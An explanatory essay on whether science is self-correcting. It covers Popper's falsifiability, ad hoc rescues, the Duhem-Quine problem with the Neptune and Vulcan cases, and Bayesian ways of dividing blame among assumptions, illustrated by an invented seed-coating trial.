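# Can science be trusted to correct itself? Falsification, blind spots and the limits of testing hypotheses

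## What it means to say that science corrects itself

Scientists make mistakes, and some reach journals and textbooks as findings. The standard reassurance is that science corrects itself, meaning that scientists find and remove false claims in the ordinary course of testing, repeating and criticising one another's work, so errors don't last. The New York Times' *It’s Science, but Not Necessarily Right* quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought wrong hypotheses "perfectly all right" because "science is a self-correcting process", but objects that correction is slower and more fitful than his words suggest.

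Examples of science correcting itself are easy to find. Scientific American's *Sometimes Science Is Wrong* describes two. In 1996 researchers announced possible signs of ancient life in a meteorite from Mars, and in 2014 astrophysicists announced direct evidence for inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded enormously fast. Almost nobody now finds the meteorite evidence persuasive, and the 2014 signal turned out to be dust. Stanford University's *Science Correcting Itself* is a catalogue of such episodes, to which researchers can submit more. The catalogue shows that correction happens, but not how often errors are corrected, because it cannot include errors that nobody has found.

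### Three readings of the claim

People who call science self-correcting may mean any of three things, and they often defend one by giving evidence for another.

The long-run reading is that inquiry continued forever would shed its errors and approach the truth. Philosophers call this the self-corrective thesis and associate it with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Romero (2016), in *The Social Epistemology of Scientific Self-Correction*, calls the thesis essential if truth is the goal of science. The thesis has no time limit, so an error that lasted five hundred years would not refute it.

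On the practical reading, science corrects itself if scientists find the errors that matter in useful time, such as before doctors have prescribed a useless drug for a decade or ten laboratories have spent their grants on a false lead. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) defends something close to this. The paper concedes that scientists resist charges of error once they have published. But promising results almost always attract rivals, who are not attached to those results and look for faults in them, and the valid results tend to win. The paper calls this "science by combat" and gives the example of the shape of the Earth. Newton deduced from his theory of gravitation that the Earth should be flattened at the poles. The French astronomer Cassini disagreed, and measurements from expeditions to Lapland and Peru settled the matter in Newton's favour after his death. Rivalry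 did find the error in this case, but whether it did so in useful time depends on who needed the answer.

In the sense that concerns the published record, science corrects itself when journals correct or retract papers once scientists know of an error. This can fail even where the other kinds of correction succeed. *Correction notices in psychology* (2020) distinguishes the normal progress of a discipline, in which new findings displace spurious ones, from the formal correction of published papers. Specialists may quietly stop believing a paper that outsiders go on reading and citing. Errors can also go unreported. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) reports 243 problematic papers on one kind of bleeding around the brain. Nobody had publicly flagged 231 of them before the investigation, although some were more than ten years old. Of 55 papers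 that had already been corrected, nine still had faulty images.

Ritchie (2020), in *Why there should never be heroes in science*, draws part of the same distinction. In the lofty sense, theories stumble towards the truth, and in the mundane sense, scientists do the "grinding, boring work" of correcting other people's mistakes. Scientists have sometimes been careful about this distinction. Felt and Frantz (2025), in *The Shifting ‘Self’ of Science’s Self-Governing Capacity*, quote a 1983 *Nature* article saying that the scientific process would probably expose fraud "in the long run", but that this "certainly does not apply to the short run".

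### The steps of a correction

On any of these readings, somebody has to do the correcting, as *Efficient Scientific Self-Correction in Times of Crisis* (2021) points out. In an invented example, a plant researcher coats 200 bean seeds with seaweed extract, leaves another 200 bare, and finds that the coated seeds sprout two days sooner. She publishes the hypothesis that the coating speeds up sprouting. But the coating does nothing. The coated seeds sprouted sooner because their trays happened to stand over a warm heating pipe. Six things now have to go right for her false claim to be corrected.

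1. The claim must make a prediction that can fail. "Coated beans sprout sooner than bare beans in the same conditions" makes one. "The coating awakens the vitality of the seed" does not, since no result would count against it. Philosophers call a hypothesis falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and Karl Popper made this the mark of a scientific claim.
2. Someone needs a test that is able to show the failure. If the researcher repeats her trial with the trays in their old places, the coated beans will win again. A trial that draws lots for the position of each tray can expose the mistake.
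3. The blame must fall on the right assumption. A second laboratory draws lots and finds no difference. The researcher replies that their extract was stale. She could be right, because the prediction rested on the freshness of the extract as well as on the hypothesis. The laboratory orders a new batch from her own supplier, and again finds nothing.
4. A better alternative must be available. Until somebody thinks of the pipe, the original two-day lead remains unexplained, and growers who saw it for themselves have a reason to hold on to the coating.
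5. Someone must run the check and publish it. A replication (the same question asked of new data) costs money and a growing season, and a journal may have little appetite for a paper reporting that nothing happened.
6. The community must heed it. Seed catalogues, textbooks and later papers have to stop repeating the claim.

If any one of these steps fails, the false claim stands. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others. Then the chance that all six succeed is 0.9^6, or about 53%. A defender of the long-run reading can reasonably reply that there will be other attempts. If five attempts each have a 53% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.47^5, or roughly 2%.

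That answer works only if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose every greenhouse in the country copies the original layout, including the pipe. Then the test cannot reveal the error, so the chance of success at that step is zero in every attempt. A blind spot is an error like this one, which the tests in use would not reveal however often scientists repeated them. Whether the optimism of the long-run reading is justified depends a good deal on how common blind spots are.

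A false claim can also be corrected without going through this chain. Nissen and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, observe that scientific claims are connected, so a false one that has become accepted as fact will begin to conflict with others until the field has to re-examine it. For example, a physiologist who knows nothing of the bean trial might show that seaweed extract cannot get through the skin of a bean, which would cast doubt on the coating even though nobody had set out to check it. But this kind of correction depends on how closely the claim is connected to others, and a small, isolated finding may never conflict with anything.

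### Inference, fallibility and evidence

A hypothesis is a claim put forward for testing. In science, a theory is a connected set of hypotheses that explains many observations, not a guess. Darwin's account of evolution is an example.

Two kinds of reasoning connect scientific ideas to observation. In deduction, if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. For example, all human beings are mortal and Socrates is a human being, so Socrates is mortal. In induction, the conclusion goes beyond the premises and can be false even if they are all true, as when someone reasons from the beans in one greenhouse to beans in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method* describes a common picture of research, the hypothetico-deductive method, in which scientists invent a hypothesis, deduce what they should observe if it is true, and then check whether they observe it.

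The argument that science will catch its present errors because it has always caught them before relies on induction, which David Hume questioned in 1739. Henderson reconstructs his reasoning in *The Problem of Induction*. People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because past loaves have. That expectation assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot prove this assumption, since nature could change its course tomorrow without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will be like the past. Hume concluded that the expectation comes from habit, not reasoning. Philosophers have offered many replies, and a significant number of them think the problem has no solution.

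Most scientists live with this by being fallibilists, who hold that any scientific belief may turn out false, however well supported. Fallibilists need not have much doubt about any particular belief. In a column for Scientific American, *If You Say ‘Science Is Right,’ You’re Wrong*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes lists the Earth's place at the centre of the universe, absolute space and time, the fixity of the continents and the cause of infectious disease as matters that scientists once thought they had resolved. Oreskes knows of nobody who expects to revise the laws of thermodynamics soon, but adds that physicists at the start of the twentieth century did not expect to rethink their foundations either. Anyone who believes that science corrects itself has to be a fallibilist to some degree, or there would be nothing to correct. But a fallibilist need not believe in self-correction,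 because a false belief can be open to revision and still never be revised.

If certainty is not on offer, scientists need a way to say how far a result should move them. Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, supplies one. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false)

In the bean example, suppose growers start at odds of 4 to 1 that the coating works, a probability of 80%. The randomized trial then finds no difference. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.1 if the coating works, since a trial can miss a real effect, and 0.9 if it does not. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 1/9, lowers them to 4/9, a probability of about 31%. A second independent trial with the same outcome lowers them to 4/81, or just under 5%. Neither trial was decisive alone,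 and a reasonable grower could still have been unsure after the first.

If the trays go back over the pipe, the coated beans have the same high probability of sprouting first whether or not the coating works. The ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 however often anyone repeats the trial. Elliott Sober makes the same point in *Is the scientific method a myth?* with two suspiciously similar student essays. Identical misspellings are strong evidence that the students copied from a common source, because they would be very unlikely otherwise. Nouns in both essays are no evidence of copying, because the essays would contain nouns either way.

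The rule does not set the growers' starting odds, and someone who starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the coating will still favour it after both trials. It also requires the probability of the result if the claim is false, which is hard to state when "false" covers explanations that nobody has thought of.

### Who relies on the claim and who doubts it

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of why a community of fallible people might keep its errors in check. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he named four norms that scientists hold one another to. One is organised scepticism, the detached scrutiny of beliefs by empirical and logical criteria, which he called "both a methodological and an institutional mandate". His argument does not depend on scientists being unusually honest, and he saw no satisfactory evidence that they are. He attributed what he called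 the "virtual absence of fraud" in science to the "rigorous policing" of scientists' work by fellow experts.

This explanation assumes that fraud is rare, which is uncertain. Weak policing would also leave few frauds on record, because nobody would have caught them. A 1983 article in *Science*, which Felt and Frantz quote, said that "no one knows whether fraud is rare or not". Their study of 898 articles in *Science* and *Nature* from 1980 to 2019 traces how the claim that science corrects itself lost ground. In the early 1980s it served as a reason to leave misconduct to scientists themselves. By 1986 a *Nature* article was calling such reassurances "no longer enough", and during the 1990s universities, funders and journals took on formal duties to investigate misconduct.

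The claim that science corrects itself remains useful in public argument, which is part of what bothers its critics. In *Towards a more self-correcting science*, the psychologist Simine Vazire notes that scientists teach it to students and repeat it when defending themselves, and asks what evidence supports it. *Four erroneous beliefs thwarting more trustworthy research* (2019) counts it among the beliefs that build resistance to reform. The worry is sensible, because fewer people will run a check if everybody trusts that someone else will. Ioannidis (2012) argues in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* that correction does not happen by default. According to *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022), those who attempt it often meet resistance.

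Oreskes disputes a different idea, that science corrects itself because scientists follow the scientific method. Some people take that method to be observation, others experiment, and others the attempt to refute theories. Oreskes argues in the Scientific American column that each has its merits but none is *the* method, because methods have varied between disciplines and over time. In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, she bases trust on scientists' sustained engagement with the world and on the social vetting of their claims through peer review, argument at conferences, and further testing when colleagues try to build on a published result, so that no one person's biases control the outcome.

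Sober seems to disagree. He holds that general norms of reasoning govern every science, whatever scientists do. One norm he proposes is the principle at work in the student essays, that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. Both can be right, because Oreskes is mostly describing practices and Sober is prescribing rules of evidence. But Oreskes's point matters more for self-correction, since a rule about what a result would show does not get anyone to produce the result. Variety of method may even help, because two methods with different weaknesses are less likely to share a blind spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts the lack of a single method as a reason for the reliability of science.

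In May 2025 the ideal of self-correction entered US government policy through an executive order, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It requires federal agencies to conduct science that is, among other things, "skeptical of its findings and assumptions" and "structured for falsifiability of hypotheses". Few scientists would object to that wording, but Nosek (2025), in *Science becomes trustworthy by constantly questioning itself*, objects to how the order uses it. He reads the order as making a single study's shortcomings a reason to disqualify its evidence, and argues that no single study is perfect and that trust comes from the accumulation of many. With time, he writes, the evidence and counterclaims "will converge toward the truth". This is the long-run reading of self-correction, but an agency needs the practical reading when it faces a decision like one behind the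 order's complaints, in which a projection about whales nearly closed a lobster fishery.

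## How a failed prediction refutes a hypothesis

A correction can begin when a false claim makes a prediction that fails. The reasoning involved is very old. *Responses to Prima Facie Falsifying Evidence* (2019) gives an example from Aristotle, who was answering Herodotus's suggestion that female fish conceive by swallowing the males' milt. If that were so, Aristotle argued, a passage would have to run from the mouth to the uterus, and dissection shows that there is none. With H for the hypothesis and O for what it predicts, the argument runs:

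- If H, then O.
- Not O.
- Therefore, not H.

Logicians call this form modus tollens. It is deductively valid, so anyone who wants to keep H has to deny one of the two premises. But inferring H from a successful prediction ("If H, then O; O; therefore H") is a fallacy, because something else may have produced O. In the invented bean trial, the coated beans sprouted first, as the researcher predicted, but the cause was a heating pipe.

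In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) built his account of science on the asymmetry between proving a universal law and refuting one. The stock example is the law that all swans are white. No number of white swans proves it, since the next swan may be black, but one black swan contradicts it.

Popper went further than the asymmetry requires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a thousand white swans do not raise confidence in the law at all. Someone who reasons by Bayes's rule would disagree. The next swan is certain to be white if the law is true and less than certain if it is false, so each white swan should make the law slightly more likely. Both sides accept that a black swan would refute the law and that no number of white ones can prove it.

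### What a theory rules out

"All swans are white" means that no swan is any other colour. Popper thought we could state every law of nature as a prohibition like this. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out a perpetual motion machine.

Popper defines falsifiability exactly in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of the 1959 book. A basic statement reports that some observable thing or event is at a particular place and time, such as "there is a black swan on this lake today". A theory is falsifiable if at least one basic statement contradicts it. The basic statements that contradict a theory are called its potential falsifiers.

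Some theories are more falsifiable than others. "Coated beans sprout sooner than bare ones" would be refuted if the bare beans sprouted first or at the same time. "Coated beans sprout 40 to 56 hours sooner" would also be refuted if they sprouted ten hours or five days sooner. Popper counted this extra risk of refutation as a merit, because the more precise claim contains more information about beans. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" can't be refuted by any weather, so it contains no information about the weather.

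Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, traced these ideas to 1919, when he was a student in Vienna. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the Sun bends light passing close to it, so stars near the Sun in the sky should appear slightly farther from it than they really are. The Sun's glare normally hides these stars, so the British astronomer Arthur Eddington compared photographs taken during a total eclipse with night-time photographs of the same stars. For light grazing the Sun, Einstein's theory predicted a shift of about 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and a calculation from Newton's physics gave about half as much. The photographs favoured Einstein's theory, but Popper was impressed because they could have contradicted it.

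Popper saw no such risk in the psychoanalytic theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. A Freudian could explain the crime by repression and the rescue by sublimation, the redirection of an impulse towards something society values. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring. Popper once told Adler about a case that did not seem to fit his theory. Adler, who had never seen the child, explained it at once and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

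The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought this unfair to Freud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts Grünbaum's point that the drowning child comes from Popper, not from Freud's case reports. Freud had also said that phobias in people with a normal sexual life would refute him. And his theory that paranoia comes from repressed homosexuality implies that paranoia should become rarer where society grows more tolerant of homosexuality. Grünbaum concluded that Freud's theory was falsifiable but badly supported, since analysts may have suggested to their patients what the patients later reported. Grünbaum seems to be right about Freud's writings. But Popper's complaint about Adler still stands, because a theorist who treats every case as a confirmation can protect any theory from refutation, even one worded so that it can be tested.

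### Rescuing a theory after it fails

Defenders of a theory can nearly always explain away a failed prediction. They can add an assumption, redefine a term or question the experimenter's competence. Popper admitted that no law of logic forbids any of this, so he proposed a rule of method. A new assumption is acceptable only if it makes the theory more falsifiable, which in practice means it must yield new predictions that could fail. This rule excludes ad hoc assumptions, which only save the theory from refutation.

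Astronomers in the early nineteenth century found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. They supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet had to be, and in 1846 found Neptune. Popper's contrasting example was Marxism, which he read as having predicted that capitalism would destroy itself and that the most developed economies would adopt common ownership first. Capitalism survived, and the first communist revolutions came in less developed countries. The Internet Encyclopedia's article explains that Marxists could blame counter-revolutionaries, but without specifying which actions were responsible or what to expect next.

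The bean researcher's excuse that the second laboratory had used stale extract passes Popper's test, because it predicts that a fresh batch will work. A claim that the coating works only when nobody is measuring would have failed the test, because no measurement could check it.

The rule can be hard to apply, and Popper got a case wrong. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving bodies shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Popper presented this as a bad rescue with no falsifiable consequences. In a later footnote to *Falsifiability* he conceded that Grünbaum had shown this to be a mistake. The suggestion was testable, though less so than Einstein's special theory of relativity.

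The rule governs what people do with a theory, so nobody can tell from its wording alone whether it will remain open to refutation. Even a falsifiable claim can go uncorrected for as long as its defenders keep finding excuses for its failed predictions.

### Claims that no observation can contradict

Some claims cannot be refuted because of their logical form. One of Popper's examples is "there are white ravens". Finding a white raven would prove it, but failing to find one would not refute it, since nobody can search the whole world, past and future. "Some dose of this vitamin cures colds" has the same form, and a trial that fails at one dose leaves all the others untested. Popper classed such claims as metaphysical when they stand alone, but they can become testable when combined with other statements. He notes that chemists searched in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels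 Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties, which gave them something definite to look for.

Finite data can neither prove nor refute a claim of the form "for every x there is some y". "All human beings are mortal" has this form, because it means that for every person there is some time at which that person dies. The deaths so far do not prove that people now living will die. A woman aged 300 would not refute the claim either, because she might die next year. Adding a deadline makes the claim refutable, since one person who reached the age of 150 would refute "Every human being dies before the age of 150".

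The long-run reading of self-correction also has this form, because on this reading, for every error, there is some time at which scientists correct it. It is therefore not a scientific hypothesis by Popper's criterion. The practical reading can be one if somebody sets a time limit for correction.

Statements of probability gave Popper more trouble, because physics is full of them. If a coin is fair, the probability of twenty heads in a row is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. Such a run is very unlikely but possible, so it does not contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair. More tosses do not help, because a longer run of heads is possible too. Strictly speaking, a probability hypothesis has no potential falsifiers. Popper acknowledged that this must look like "a fatal blow" to his ideas.

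His solution was another rule, under which scientists decide to treat highly improbable outcomes as if the hypothesis prohibited them. They have to choose those outcomes carefully, because any particular sequence of twenty tosses is as improbable as twenty heads. For instance, they might agree beforehand to reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair if 100 tosses give fewer than 40 heads or more than 60. A fair coin does this about 3.5% of the time, so the rule will sometimes reject a true hypothesis, which modus tollens with true premises can never do. Most trials in medicine and psychology work this way, as does the bean trial, because patients and seeds vary, so refutations in these fields have an error rate.

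### Observations are fallible too

Even the simple swan case needs the premise that somebody saw a black swan, and that report could be mistaken. The bird might have been a goose, or a white swan covered in oil. Popper held that experience may move people to accept a basic statement but cannot justify it, any more than "thumping the table" can. Observers can test a report by deducing a further statement from it and checking that, but they could then test the further statement too, and so on without end. In practice they stop at statements that are easy to check and on which they agree, and they accept these by decision. Popper compared this to a trial by jury, in which the jurors reach a verdict by following a procedure, the court treats the verdict as fact, and a later court may quash it.

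Popper also did not think that a single contrary report was enough. He held that scientists should regard a theory as falsified only if they find a reproducible effect that contradicts it. He mentions the American physicist Dayton Miller, who repeated Michelson's experiment at Mount Wilson between 1921 and 1926 and got a positive result, although he had earlier confirmed the negative one. Later tests were negative again, and physicists attributed Miller's result to unknown sources of error. If they had accepted it, they would have had grounds for rejecting relativity.

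The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected that a theory which scientists have agreed to call "falsified" may still be true, so they could discard a true theory and accept a false one. Popper would have to reply that anyone can reopen the verdict. That is reasonable, but it means that refutations are also fallible, and that scientists who have wrongly rejected a theory need somebody to correct them too.

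### Is falsification a myth?

Scientific American's *The Idea That a Scientific Theory Can Be ‘Falsified’ Is a Myth* argues that falsification "cannot work even in principle". The biologist J. B. S. Haldane supposedly said that he would lose faith in evolution if fossil rabbits were found in the Precambrian, the period before complex animals appear in the fossil record. But scientists would need theories from physics, chemistry and geology to identify and date such a fossil, and they also need several theories to derive a prediction. A failed prediction therefore shows only that two sets of theories disagree. Citing Thomas Kuhn, the article adds that physicists kept Newton's laws for decades although Mercury's orbit contradicted them.

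Popper had granted most of this in 1934. "No conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced," he wrote, because a defender can always call the results unreliable or the discrepancy merely apparent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also did not require scientists to drop a theory that had failed somewhere when they had nothing better. The survival of Newton's laws is therefore a weak counterexample to his view. The article argues effectively against the slogan that one bad result disproves a theory, but Popper did not hold that view.

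"Even in principle" also seems too strong. If Precambrian rabbits turned up in a dozen quarries and several independent dating methods agreed on their age, biologists would have to give up an important assumption, even if they took a while to decide which one. That decision is the Duhem-Quine problem, and it is a separate step from recognizing that some assumption is wrong.

The article is right that falsification can be misused. Opponents of vaccination or climate science often produce one discrepant result and claim to have falsified the consensus, and the article advises people to judge by the preponderance of evidence instead. But Popper already required a falsifying effect to be reproducible, so one discrepant result isn't enough. And the preponderance of evidence could never shift if scientists did not count failed predictions against a theory.

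### What a passed test is worth

Popper called a theory corroborated when it has survived serious attempts to refute it, and better corroborated the riskier those attempts were. He denied that corroboration makes a theory true, or even probably true. Corroboration describes a theory's past performance, and Popper agreed with Hume that past performance gives no reason to expect future success.

Suppose an engineer has to choose between the textbook laws of mechanics and a rival set that fits every observation so far but implies that her bridge will float away next Tuesday. The philosopher Wesley Salmon asked what reason Popper could give her for trusting the textbook, since there are infinitely many such rivals and past evidence contradicts none of them. Peter Urbach added that Popper gave every universal hypothesis a probability of zero, which makes a corroborated theory no more probable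 than a refuted one.

Popper's defenders, notably David Miller, reply that the critics are demanding something nobody can have. If Hume was right, they argue, there is no good reason to expect any theory to keep succeeding, and calling the expectation "induction" does not supply one. But reason can still eliminate mistakes. In their view, the engineer should use the textbook laws because they have survived criticism and their serious competitors have not, and she needs no further guarantee. This is a fair answer where the competitors have failed their tests, but it is much less convincing for the laws in the floating bridge example, which no test has yet contradicted and every sane engineer dismisses anyway. Objections like these led many philosophers of science to abandon Popper's account.

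Science could keep getting rid of false theories without approaching the truth, since there may be no end of them. Popper tried to solve this problem by defining verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth. Roughly, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it implies every truth the other implies and no additional falsehoods, and also implies either more truths or fewer falsehoods. In 1974 Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory.

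The swans show why. If we add the truth that all swans hatch from eggs to the false theory that all swans are white, the larger theory implies a new truth but also a new falsehood, that all swans are white and hatch from eggs. Removing a falsehood does not work either. If we start with the theory that all swans are white and none can fly, then drop the part about flying, the shorter theory no longer implies that swans cannot fly. But it also no longer implies "either some swans are not white, or no swan can fly", which is true because some swans are black. Popper accepted that his definition had failed, but still thought the idea useful for comparing theories.

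### Falsifiability as an official standard

In 1993 the US Supreme Court brought falsifiability into the law of evidence. The plaintiffs in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused two boys' birth defects. Lower courts had excluded their expert witnesses for using methods that other scientists did not generally accept. The Supreme Court told federal judges to decide for themselves whether expert testimony is reliable. It suggested that they ask, among other things, whether the expert's theory or technique can be tested and has been, and it quoted Popper on falsifiability.

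The philosopher Susan Haack has objected that Popper was an odd choice of authority, because judges want to know whether a method is reliable and he denied that passing tests could ever show that. Falsifiability alone is a weak requirement, since a sufficiently specific horoscope meets it. But the Court also told judges to consider the method's known error rate, peer review, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among scientists. An error rate from past cases is good evidence of reliability for anyone who accepts induction, as courts do. Asking whether a theory can be tested still helps keep out testimony that no result could count against.

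The 2025 executive order on "gold standard science" likewise asks federal agencies for falsifiable hypotheses. Its wording concerns hypotheses, so it gives no reason to dismiss data collected without trying to test a theory, such as whale counts or rainfall records, though a hostile reader might use it that way. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that many ordinary observations and experiments are of this kind. A whale count can still supply the basic statements for testing a hypothesis, such as a projection of how many whales will be alive in ten years. The agency can announce beforehand which counts would show the projection to be wrong. If the projection is probabilistic, the agency will also have to decide how improbable a count must be before it gives the projection up.

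## Which assumption takes the blame when a test fails

When the second laboratory in the bean example found no difference between coated and bare seeds, the researcher blamed stale extract. She broke no rule of logic, because her prediction did not follow from her hypothesis alone. Let H be the hypothesis and A the auxiliary assumptions, meaning everything else that the prediction depends on, such as the freshness of the extract. The argument then runs:

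- If H and A are both true, then O.
- Not O.
- Therefore, H and A are not both true.

This is still modus tollens, and still valid, but it doesn't show whether H is false, A is false, or both. A usually stands for many assumptions. If a prediction depends on a hypothesis and ten auxiliary assumptions, 2,047 combinations of true and false would explain its failure, and the hypothesis is true in 1,023 of them.

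Philosophers call this problem holist underdetermination. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic account in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes his conclusion that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups, and that a failed experiment "does not designate which one should be changed".

Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's 1850 experiment on light. Light bends when it enters water, and two theories explained why. Newton's followers held that light is a stream of particles, which speed up because water attracts them. In the rival theory, light is a wave that slows down in water. Given how much light bends, the particle theory implied that it travels about a third faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied that it travels about a quarter slower. Foucault found that light is slower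 in water, and the physicist François Arago took this to refute the particle theory.

Duhem disagreed with Arago that Foucault's experiment had ruled out particles of light. He argued that it had refuted, as a whole, the system from which Newton's followers derived their prediction, which included an assumption about how water acts on the particles. Physicists could have dropped that assumption and kept the particles. Duhem was sure they would have succeeded if they had thought it worth the trouble, but nobody did the work, so his claim is untested. He was still right to be cautious. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light does come in separate packets, now called photons, although they are not Newton's particles.

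### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers faced Duhem's problem twice in the nineteenth century, and the same response succeeded once and failed once. It succeeded with the discovery of Neptune. By the mid-1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes, roughly a fifteenth of the width of the Moon, from the position calculated from Newton's laws. The calculation also assumed that astronomers knew of every planet large enough to affect its orbit. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's laws, dropped that assumption, and worked out where an eighth planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched from Berlin and found Neptune on the first night, within a degree of Le Verrier's predicted position.

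In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, by about 574 arcseconds a century on modern figures. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these. The remainder would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree, but it was too large to be a measurement error. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which became known as Vulcan, or a group of smaller bodies.

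Several observers then reported seeing Vulcan. A French country doctor said he had watched it cross the Sun in 1859, and two American astronomers reported it during the eclipse of 1878. Nobody could find it again where these sightings implied it should be. This did not settle the matter, because the searches also relied on auxiliary assumptions. The Sun's glare might have hidden the planet, or the missing mass might have been a belt of asteroids. Le Verrier died in 1877 still believing in Vulcan, and astronomers were still searching for it in 1908.

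A few astronomers blamed Newton's law instead. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's orbit would match observations if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2. Better calculations of the Moon's motion ruled this out within ten years. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, which he had not designed to explain Mercury, predicts the extra 43 arcseconds a century, so this time the fault was in H, Newton's law.

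Duhem hoped that scientists' "good sense" would tell them when to give up a hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Neptune and Vulcan show how little help that is. This seems right, since Le Verrier's judgment was presumably as good in 1859 as in 1846. Popper's rule against ad hoc rescues does not distinguish the two cases either, because Vulcan was as testable an idea as Neptune. Blaming an unseen planet was more reasonable the second time, because it had worked the first time. It was still wrong, and the correction took 56 years.

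Astronomers now face a similar choice about galaxies. The outer stars of many galaxies orbit too fast to be held by the gravity of the matter that telescopes can detect. Most astronomers infer unseen "dark" matter, as earlier astronomers inferred Neptune, while a minority would change the law of gravity. *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) turns this into an exercise in which physics students state the hypotheses, derive the prediction and suggest which auxiliary assumption to change. It adds that nobody can be sure the list of assumptions is complete, a difficulty Duhem also saw.

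### What people can believe and what they can reasonably believe

Duhem was writing about physics, but in 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all beliefs. Suppose a man who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street walks along it and sees none. He could give up the belief, or he could decide that he is on the wrong street, mistaken about what brick looks like, or hallucinating. Quine argued that he could keep the belief "come what may" by changing enough of his other beliefs, including his beliefs about logic.

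Quine thought that people faced with a surprise usually change as few beliefs as they can, choosing those that matter least to the rest. Other writers went further, reasoning that if evidence cannot determine which belief to give up, something else must. Some sociologists of science proposed that scientists' careers, politics and alliances determine this.

Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objected that this confuses what people *can* keep believing with what they can *rationally* keep believing. People can hold on to a belief against overwhelming evidence, but Laudan found no argument in Quine for the stronger claim that doing so is always reasonable. If it were, it would be as reasonable to think the Earth flat as to think it round.

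Laudan also asked what it means to "reconcile" a theory with a failed prediction. The easy way is to delete the assumption that linked them. If the bean researcher stopped assuming anything about the freshness of anyone's extract, no failed trial would contradict her hypothesis, but the hypothesis would no longer predict the result of any trial. She would also lose her first trial as evidence, since that depended on fresh extract too. The harder way is to replace the faulty assumption with one that predicts what happened, as Le Verrier did with Neptune. Laudan points out that nobody has proved that such a replacement always exists, and that Quine conceded this around 1962. Duhem's confidence that someone could have repaired the particle theory of light relied on the same unproven claim. Even if a replacement did exist, adopting it would still have to be more reasonable than giving up the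 theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry defends Quine against Laudan. Laudan relies on principles of good reasoning to rule out the silly options, but on Quine's view those principles are themselves beliefs that people can revise. Laudan's argument assumes that they stay fixed, which is what Quine disputes. This seems right as a defence of Quine, but it doesn't much help someone defending a hypothesis in a laboratory. Scientists on both sides of a dispute about seaweed extract accept the same logic and nearly the same standards of evidence, and a researcher who gave up either to save her coating would lose the argument. Quine's point also doesn't establish that scientists choose which assumption to blame because of their careers or politics. That is a separate claim about what scientists do, and the entry reports that many philosophers find the historical case studies offered for it unconvincing.

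Laudan leaves a practical question open, though. If some ways of assigning blame are more reasonable than others, scientists need to know which.

### Dividing the blame by probability

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling worked out how a scientist can use Bayes's rule to divide the blame among her assumptions instead of choosing one. She can lower her confidence in each assumption by an amount that depends on how well its being false would explain the failure.

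Suppose the bean researcher gives her hypothesis (H) a probability of 0.9, and gives the assumption that the second laboratory's extract was fresh (A) a probability of 0.6. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that learning about one would tell her nothing about the other. To keep the arithmetic simple, the trial cannot fail if both are true, and is equally likely to fail in every other case. The failure rules out the first row of this table, and the other three rows keep their proportions:

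| Coating works (H) | Extract fresh (A) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.54 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| No | Yes | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| No | No | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The probability that the coating works falls from 0.9 to 0.78, and the probability that the extract was fresh falls from 0.6 to 0.13. On these figures, her excuse was reasonable.

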